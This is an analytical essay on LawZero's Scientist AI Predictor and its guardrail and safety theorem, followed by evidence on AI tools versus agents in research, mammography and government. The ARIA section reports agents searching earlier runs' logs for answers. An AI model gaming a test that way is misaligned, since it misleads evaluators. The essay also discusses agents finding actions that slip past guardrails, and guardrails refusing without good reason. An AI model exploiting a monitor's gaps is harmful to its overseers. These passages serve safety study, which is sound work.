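LawZero published the detailed design in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement, together with any context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. Ordinary language models also calculate probabilities, but for which words come next, so they estimate what somebody would write about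 the weather in Montreal.

LawZero would train the Predictor on much the same text as a language model but label the text differently, in a process it calls contextualisation. Direct measurements, outputs of programs that were actually run, and proven theorems would be labelled as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something a particular source said, with the place and date. "Red is the best colour" becomes a fact about the person who said it. Even a false sentence gives the Predictor a true record that somebody wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would tend to repeat them, whereas the Predictor would learn more about the people making them.

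Most interesting questions are about things that nobody has measured or proved, such as what a government intends, so the Predictor would have few labelled facts to learn from. The design therefore requires it to estimate whether claims are true. Whenever the training data include a record that somebody claimed X, the Predictor must consider the truth of X as one possible explanation for the record, alongside others such as the writer's motives, and give X a probability that fits with everything else in the data. A real fact tends to get a high probability because it explains so much at once. If a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, that helps to explain trial results, doctors' remarks and patients' posts in several languages.

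The Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute exactly at such a scale. The posterior consists of the probabilities that result from starting with a broad set of possible explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then reweighting them all by how well they account for the data. Bengio and his colleagues call the Predictor "honest" because its answers, though they can be wrong, depend only on the starting assumptions and the data, and not on what will happen once somebody reads them.

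A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system combines these into an answer whose reasoning a person can trace. The Explainer doesn't need to be neutral, and it may produce a misleading argument as long as the Predictor rates it correctly.

Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and his colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will interpret factual statements as people intend them. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) told an audience member that this would be the hardest part, because the meaning of an unobserved statement might drift. For example, "X is true" could come to mean something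 closer to "an expert would say X". The Predictor would then be imitating people again, and its answers might still look normal.

### The footballer who throws the game

Accuracy alone would not make a predictor safe, because a predictor with some influence can make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

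If somebody paid the footballer after every match for a correct forecast, he would soon learn this trick. Paying him only to work out the results of old matches would give him no reason to throw a game. The Predictor is trained in the second way, on a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward or select a version because of what its answers cause. They may not even keep the version whose forecasts turned out best in use, since that would favour versions that steer events. What happens after release can enter the training data for a later version, but only as ordinary records. Bengio and his colleagues call this property consequence-invariance.

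The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. It learns this through questions of the form "if the answer given were 70 per cent, how likely would the event be?" Some answers become accurate because they are given. If a trusted system publishes a 2 per cent chance of a bank run, savers stay calm and the forecast is about right. If it publishes 95 per cent, they queue to withdraw their money and that forecast is about right too. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. Separate code with explicit rules makes the choice, for example by preferring the safer of two consistent forecasts. The rule is sensible, but it means the system as a whole sometimes chooses between outcomes. Fornasiere and his colleagues add that getting accurate answers to such "if" questions is still an open problem.

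The same separate code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, also runs a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. The guardrail's test is how much the release would raise the odds of harm. If the chance of harm were 1 per cent with no answer, releasing the figure would multiply the odds by about 42. The method assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is often untrue in, say, an emergency ward.

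Researchers have long worried that a model might contain information that it fails to report, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers can be trusted, although it may still answer "unknown" when it has enough information to answer. For a guardrail, this is better than a confident wrong answer, because the scaffold can treat "unknown" as a reason to block. However, the system will sometimes refuse for no good reason.

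### The safety theorem

Even if an ideal Predictor would be harmless, real training produces an imperfect one, which might underestimate risks in exactly the pattern that lets a disaster past the guardrail. Bengio and his colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this, given certain assumptions.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. They then group all possible Predictors into bands by loss, a score for how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training:

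chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

As an invented example, suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines long because it only averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

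The argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and his colleagues imagine the Predictor screening a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies each, and the Predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

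They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so tiny because it does assume independence. A Predictor that had never learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmful could pass all 10,000 replies because of that one gap, and the share of such Predictors might be nearer to 1 per cent. They concede a version of this point in an appendix, which says that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

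Bengio's talk has a useful example for *C*. Suppose that only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn in a game of Go, and that a player needs about 100 such moves to win. Someone playing at random would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. AlphaGo still wins, because its developers trained it to win. Training can therefore find something very rare when it searches for it. Consequence-invariance is meant to remove that search. If training contains no information about what the answers lead to, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect *C* to be far smaller than it is for a Go program, though it doesn't establish how small.

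Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers also can't sample untrained networks that predict well and count the dangerous ones, because random networks almost never predict well. Bengio and his colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Consequence-invariance in its formal sense is also difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

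The argument has other untested assumptions:

- **The ideal Predictor is safe enough.** The guardrail judges answers one at a time, and small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold.
- **The data cover the relevant dangers.** The theorem measures safety against the best estimate from the available data. If the data give no hint of a hazard, even the ideal Predictor will miss it.
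- **The starting assumptions and the data are neutral.** Somebody could in principle select the data so that honest predictions lead to harm.

A simpler result does not depend on *C* being small. As computing power increases, the Predictor approaches the ideal one, so if the ideal Predictor is safe behind its guardrail, the real one is also safe in the limit. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current models, which some experiments suggest become more prone to deception as developers scale them up. However, the result does not specify how much computing power is enough.

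The 2026 paper leaves experiments to future work. It suggests checking, for instance, whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X" in subjects where it has seen few established facts. Fornasiere and his colleagues say that tests of each component, at increasing scales, are under way. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists what the safety case does not cover: deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

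### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The gap in the safety case concerning agents matters commercially because customers want agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had talked too much about systems without agency, when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents".

His short-term answer is to sell the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. A system needs no goals to predict that an action is likely to cause harm, and that prediction is enough to block the action. His longer-term answer is to build an agent by adding a scaffold around the Predictor. The scaffold would list possible actions and have the Predictor estimate the chance that each one achieves the user's goal and the chance that it stays within safety limits. The scaffold would then choose an action, carry it out, record the result and repeat the process.

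In a hypothetical example, a company wants to move its customer records to a new server by Monday. The Predictor estimates that a quick method has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the deadline and a 4 per cent chance of losing data. A slower method has an 85 per cent chance of meeting the deadline and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing data. If the scaffold's rule is to reject anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of losing data, it selects the slower method. An auditor can read both the goal and the limit in the code, which is an improvement over a model whose goals nobody can locate.

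By Karnofsky's test, the Predictor is still a tool, but the whole system is an agent. Bengio and his colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even when its Predictor is not. The auditable code lets people see what the agent is aiming at, but the agent still makes the decision. A company could turn the system back into a tool by requiring human approval, but it would be as tempted as any other company to remove that requirement.

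The 2025 paper warns of much the same procedure as a form of misuse, in which bad actors could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happens after each action. Bengio's agent differs because it has a guardrail and uses the Predictor in ways that are supposed to preserve its guarantees. These differences matter, but they depend on whoever runs the scaffold.

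Building an agent also makes the technical problem harder. A guardrail that checks ordinary questions will occasionally be wrong, usually with little consequence. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action is more likely to run into these errors, because an action looks better than it should when the Predictor has missed its danger. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that considers 100,000 harmful actions will find about ten that get through, and some may score very well on the user's goal.

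Bengio raised this problem himself in the interview and compared it to jailbreaking, in which people find wordings that get past a model's safety training. Part of his answer is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the scaffold can reject an action when reliability is low. This doesn't help when the Predictor is confidently wrong, and the 2026 paper says that any Predictor with finite training may be confidently wrong on a few questions. Bengio says that the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to a suitably trained agent, but the 2026 paper leaves that case for later work.

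Specifying the harm also becomes harder. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. They say their definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail and their analysis use it. But once an agent searches for plans that the guardrail will accept, the definition has to withstand an optimiser. For example, the server rule above forbids losing data but not copying it somewhere insecure.

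*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection in a larger system, combined with independent checks and operational controls. This role is more defensible than making the Predictor the sole guarantor of safety. It also means that the system again needs structure, and checks that don't all fail together.

### Cost and late arrival

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that it would be as technically sound in practice as on paper. They also argue that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hopes to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

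LawZero could save most of that money by retraining an existing language model. But an existing model has already learned by imitating people, which the design is supposed to avoid. The 2026 paper therefore requires the Predictor to be trained from scratch, and uses retrained models only to test whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. The theorem would not apply to a retrained model, though it might still be a better guardrail than companies have now.

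Using the system could also take a lot of computation. To choose among ten actions, the scaffold described above needs ten estimates of success, ten of harm, and one of the harm from doing nothing. Each estimate may be an average over several sets of hypotheses from the Explainer. An ordinary agent can produce its next action without these estimates. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and that may be true of the Predictor's training. But running the finished product would still take extra computation, and the guardrail would block some useful answers.

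Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more to train than other frontier models, since it can reuse the same networks, methods and raw text. He also thinks it might turn out more capable, because its training aims at what is true. Wiblin was sceptical and asked why, in that case, the leading companies weren't investing in it. Bengio answered that they did not understand the idea, as he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current approach. He said they have the money to try a different approach but can't spare the attention.

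The race objection also applies to research. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main rival if the approach failed. He suggested that a company already losing might have more reason to gamble on something different. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company.

Bengio did not promise that the work would be finished soon enough. He said that LawZero needed a year or two of faster engineering, with more computing power and staff, and that with stakes this high it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. That is a good argument for funding the research, but a much weaker one for a company in a race to wait for the results.

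The guardrail is the easiest part to adopt, because a company can attach it to an agent it already sells. It is also the easiest to remove, and Bengio acknowledges that somebody could do so. He now considers it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power than that people will lose control of AI by accident. He therefore wants international agreements alongside the technical work.

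## What AI has done for research, medicine and public decisions, as a tool and as an agent

Scientist AI is still mostly a design, but scientists and doctors have used other systems long enough to test the premise that tools can deliver most of the benefits people want from AI. For each system, it is more useful to ask who chose the question, who acted and who checked the result than to rely on its marketing label. A product sold as an assistant may act without approval, and people may steer an "autonomous" one throughout.

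### AlphaFold and the unstudied proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, biologists had published about 130,000 unique structures this way. Then Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its genetic code, and in July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions.

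Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release of AlphaFold as a natural experiment. Of 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8 per cent already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about these proteins but a great deal about the rest, so comparing the two groups should show its effects. Basic research on the proteins without experimental structures rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others.

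Biologists solved about as many protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold as before, and often used its predictions to help. Researchers can turn X-ray data into a structure much more easily if they have a similar one to start from. Among proteins with no relative whose structure was already known, the probability of using such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Hill and Stein caution that the experiments may also have continued because experts, many with tenure, prefer the work they trained for.

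AlphaFold is almost purely a tool, since a biologist picks the protein and can check the predicted shape in the laboratory. Its benefits so far are clearest in basic biology. Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug research, which they measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their estimate is noisy, covers only three years, and misses the many tests that drug companies keep private.

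Innovation Growth Lab (2025) was more optimistic, finding that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab controlled the methods. A citation in a clinical article also doesn't mean that a treatment is close. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists need to learn more about the newly visible proteins before anyone can target them with drugs. An agent might speed up that work, but much of it happens at a laboratory bench.

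### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

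People chose the problems the AI worked on. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem, including some to prove and some to disprove.

They also tried some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other Clay problems, showed them the Euler solution, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the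 Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

Nobody approved the steps in between, and nobody could have, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. A person who read one message a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 22 years to read them all.

Checking the result was much easier. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but that is a small job compared with supervising the search. The agents had little power to do harm, because they mostly read a stored copy of the internet, ran code and wrote to one another. OpenAI says it kept them isolated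 and monitored.

The agents relied heavily on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows, but the outside force their method required was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents started from this strategy, as did a rival team of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The pair had spent about a year using language models to work through the mathematical possibilities, according to Scientific American, and progress was slow until August, when they proved that the Euler equations break down under an outside force.

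Autonomy alone may not explain the difference between their year and OpenAI's 88 hours, because OpenAI also had a stronger model that nobody outside could use, several million dollars' worth of computing, and a rumour that the problem could be solved. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from his team's use of its products. OpenAI denies seeing the work, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from that use helped to improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations break down with no outside force at all, which the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog. The agents were fast, but the episode leaves open whether people directing their own AI could have solved the problem.

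### Choosing experiments

Much of science consists of deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single high-end chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts direct the same agent under the same limits, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

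Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. The eight problems varied a lot, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and wrote the scoring code, and they admit that both suit machines. Each experiment gets a quick, reliable score, which is rare at the frontier of research. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to see how much of an improvement was luck, whereas the strongest experts did so from the start.

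Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found that none contained a newly invented component. Most tuned or combined published methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so this result does not prove that models cannot do original research. About 92 per cent of the experts' solutions were also tunings or combinations, and the rest modified something that already existed.

TasteVal's main gap for the argument about tools is that it compares an agent with experts who were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A scientist who asked Opus 5.5 for suggestions and rejected the bad ones might do better than either, or might just slow the model down.

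ARIA, a British public research funder, took a different approach to the same skill. Its paper *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws that contradict those on Earth, so a model can't recall the answers from textbooks. ARIA's staff built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model take turns proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test and running the experiments on simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

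Albert discovered all five laws of the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini version did find every law in a world about cause and effect. Neither version found more than three of the five laws in any of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. Stronger models have come out since.

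Albert's results show that agents can work out rules they have never seen, but users cannot yet rely on them to do so. ARIA also had to isolate each run, because agents sometimes looked for the answers in the logs of earlier attempts. This invalidates any check that depends on independent attempts, as Vaid's experiments with shared files also suggest, even though reading a colleague's notes is sensible in ordinary scientific work.

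### Whether AI narrows research

A tool can help every scientist who uses it and still be bad for science, if it draws them all towards the same problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, identified which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. To measure breadth, the team represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers, apparently because AI is most useful where data are plentiful.

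Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But they measured a difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. The range of topics in the other 99 per cent may not have changed. Most of the AI in their data also predates language models.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whole fields, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed after language models became popular. Computer science had already been narrowing for years as researchers converged on deep learning. Biomedical papers did seem to become more alike after 2022, but most of this effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out standard passages about things like licences and authors' contributions.

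AlphaFold seems to have broadened the range of proteins that structural biologists study. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that the share of new experimental structures that came from unfamiliar kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold and from proteins for which it made confident predictions.

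Sun and colleagues explain the difference by where a tool helps most. In an invented example, a tool raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent on a familiar protein and from 5 to 20 per cent on an obscure one. Some scientists will then switch to the obscure protein because its chance of success has quadrupled. A tool that works only where data are plentiful has the opposite effect. This would also explain why surveys that combine all kinds of AI disagree. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that AI-based papers cluster on fewer topics, while *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI with more novelty, especially where researchers adapt it to their own field.

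Agents might narrow research more than tools do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had agents produce 219,655 research ideas from recent papers and explicitly told them to be novel. The ideas were 7.5 per cent less varied than human papers from the same research areas, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. *rTaste* (2026) similarly found that newer models were better at taking a paper's obvious next steps than at moving beyond it.

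No scientist sorted through the ideas in Tang and Yang's study, as one would when using a model as a tool. If people are good at spotting the unusual idea in a dull list, removing them from the process harms science in a way that an efficiency score like TasteVal's would miss. But none of these studies measured how good people are at that.

### Reading mammograms

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The software scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the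 score, and marked anything suspicious. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

The trial then followed the women for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
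| Cancers found in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent in the interim results. Most uses of AI have weaker evidence to support them.

The percentages overstate the software's benefit a little. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later, and that reduction could easily be chance. Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some would eventually have become dangerous, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have caused trouble. The improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which often stay harmless. That is encouraging,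 but the trial has not yet shown that fewer women die.

For diagnosis, the Swedish software was a tool. Its one small independent power was deciding which scans got a single reader. A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot gave its software more power. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women and that the software could declare a low-risk scan normal without any radiologist looking at it. By Karnofsky's test, that makes it an agent, like Utah's acne software once the doctors stop checking first. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support, and the researchers compared the outcome with a standard double reading of the same women's scans.

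The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent, according to a summary by the Institut national du cancer (2026). The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 without it, but it called back 14.8 per cent more women, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse.

These gains can be split between the software's use as an agent and its use as a tool. As an agent, it cleared scans that no radiologist read, which saved labour but could not find cancers. The extra cancers and extra recalls must therefore have come from the scans that radiologists read with the software's help, where it worked as a tool.

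*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger British trial of software in place of the second reader, involving 700,000 women at 30 sites. One radiologist will still read every scan, so a person remains in charge of most of the decision.

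### Group statements and forecasts

Evidence about public decisions is thinner, partly because the effects of a policy are harder to follow up than the result of a mammogram. The best-known experiments involve the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). In small groups in Britain, each member wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings, showed the group the winning draft, collected criticisms, and wrote a revised version.

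More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine was a tool, because the researchers chose the questions and the members judged the statements. But it also selected which drafts the members saw, and the quality of its selection depended on how accurately it predicted their views.

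A 56 per cent preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. People's liking for a statement is also weak evidence that a policy based on it would work. A more basic difficulty is that people who distrust AI mediation may not take part, which would limit its usefulness. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people.

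Forecasting has a clearer measure of success, because events settle each question. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines.

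The systems in these contests made their forecasts without human help, but a forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. A finance ministry could therefore use professional-quality AI forecasts and still make every decision itself. Metaculus did not test whether such forecasts would improve officials' decisions.

### Proposals for government

Several writers have proposed how governments should use such systems. The political economist Andy Hall, in *Building Political Superintelligence*, wants AI to inform voters and officials, to represent citizens, and to operate under rules that the companies can't rewrite at will. Informing people would mostly require tools, such as systems that help legislators draft bills or find problems in government data. Representing citizens would require agents, and Hall imagines a personal delegate that watches council meetings, comments on regulations,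 claims benefits its owner hadn't applied for, and perhaps recommends how to vote.

Hall's own experiments are a good reason for caution about the delegates. When Hall asked an AI system to recommend votes on shareholder proposals, it matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. In another experiment, agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. The tools have problems too. In Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read plenty of material from the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

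Hall regards these as design problems and suggests working on them where mistakes do little harm, such as in shareholder votes and school board meetings. This resembles Karnofsky's idea of extending autonomy as evidence builds up. But Hall also writes that if a person must approve every decision, AI government loses the speed and scale that make it attractive.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, worries more about governments falling behind. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and may be unable to manage the problems that advanced AI creates. She recommends removing needless barriers to adoption and bringing more technical expertise into government. Another Forethought essay, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), proposes developing particular applications faster, including ones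 that help people forecast and negotiate. This approach suits the tool path unusually well, because it would have developers build useful things sooner rather than stop.

None of these proposals counts as a benefit yet. The Metaculus results and the Habermas Machine come closest to being evidence for them, but these were tests of advice and drafting, not of government.

### Which benefits came from which

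AI tools led to the new research on neglected proteins and helped doctors find more cancers in screening. Agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the efficient experiments in TasteVal, and the Spanish software saved radiologists' time by acting alone. In these cases, the benefits that patients would notice have come mostly from tools, as Aguirre would expect.

Timing is part of the explanation. Biologists have had AlphaFold's predictions since 2021, and the Swedish trial finished enrolling women in 2022. Agents became good at long tasks only recently, and a trial of a medical agent that started today would take years to report. Agents have also done best where a computer can easily check their answers, as Lean does for a proof and a scoring program does for a machine-learning experiment. Leaving a person out of the search does little harm in those cases because the computer can catch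 mistakes, whereas a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

We can't yet credit the rest of the benefits to either tools or agents, because hardly any studies have given the same task to people working alone, people with an AI tool, and an agent. The Swedish trial had no group in which the software read scans alone, and TasteVal didn't test experts with AI advice. Meta-analyses of people working with AI have collected such comparisons for simpler tasks.

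## Why agents tend to outperform tools, and what human review costs

When a company replaces a tool with an agent, the software makes a decision that a person used to make. The company gains if the person was slower, more expensive or wrong more often than the software. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised) that companies will usually gain. He also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, so a developer who kept to tools would have products that were less intelligent as well as less profitable for companies to use.

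### Results and advice

People mostly want advice for the result it helps them get. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere, and Gwern assumes that most drivers would rather get there without driving. An investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip about a share price that will last only microseconds. A tool does only part of the job, so a company that sells an agent to do all of it has the better product. Gwern accepts that laws, rare disasters and the fear that a whole fleet of machines will fail at once may slow the switch to agents, or stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to switch to continue.

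Developers have so far done what he predicted. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they did so because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them.

People do want to keep some of the work, though. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* describes a survey that asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for some version of meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Those hopes are compatible, but employers and employees may disagree about which parts are tedious.

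### Choosing what to learn from

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that a learner that can choose its examples needs fewer of them. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound melts somewhere within a range of 1,000 degrees and wants the answer to the nearest degree. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 attempts. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take only 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, where choosing the examples cuts the number needed from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*), with *ε* being the tolerated error.

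He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A model can focus on the most relevant parts of its input, spend longer on hard questions, select its own training examples, or help design its successor. AlphaGo reached roughly professional strength by studying records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. His clearest case is a robot learning to grip objects. A large collection of random arm movements might not include any successful grips, so a system trained on it would have no success to learn from. A robot that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will improve.

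Most of these choices don't take a decision away from anybody. A translation model that focuses on certain words affects nothing outside the computer, and if it then gives its translation to a person, it is still a tool by Karnofsky's test. AlphaGo could have trained against itself for months and then only recommended moves. Gwern uses "action" so broadly that much of his evidence shows only that a good tool must be free to make choices during its own computation and training.

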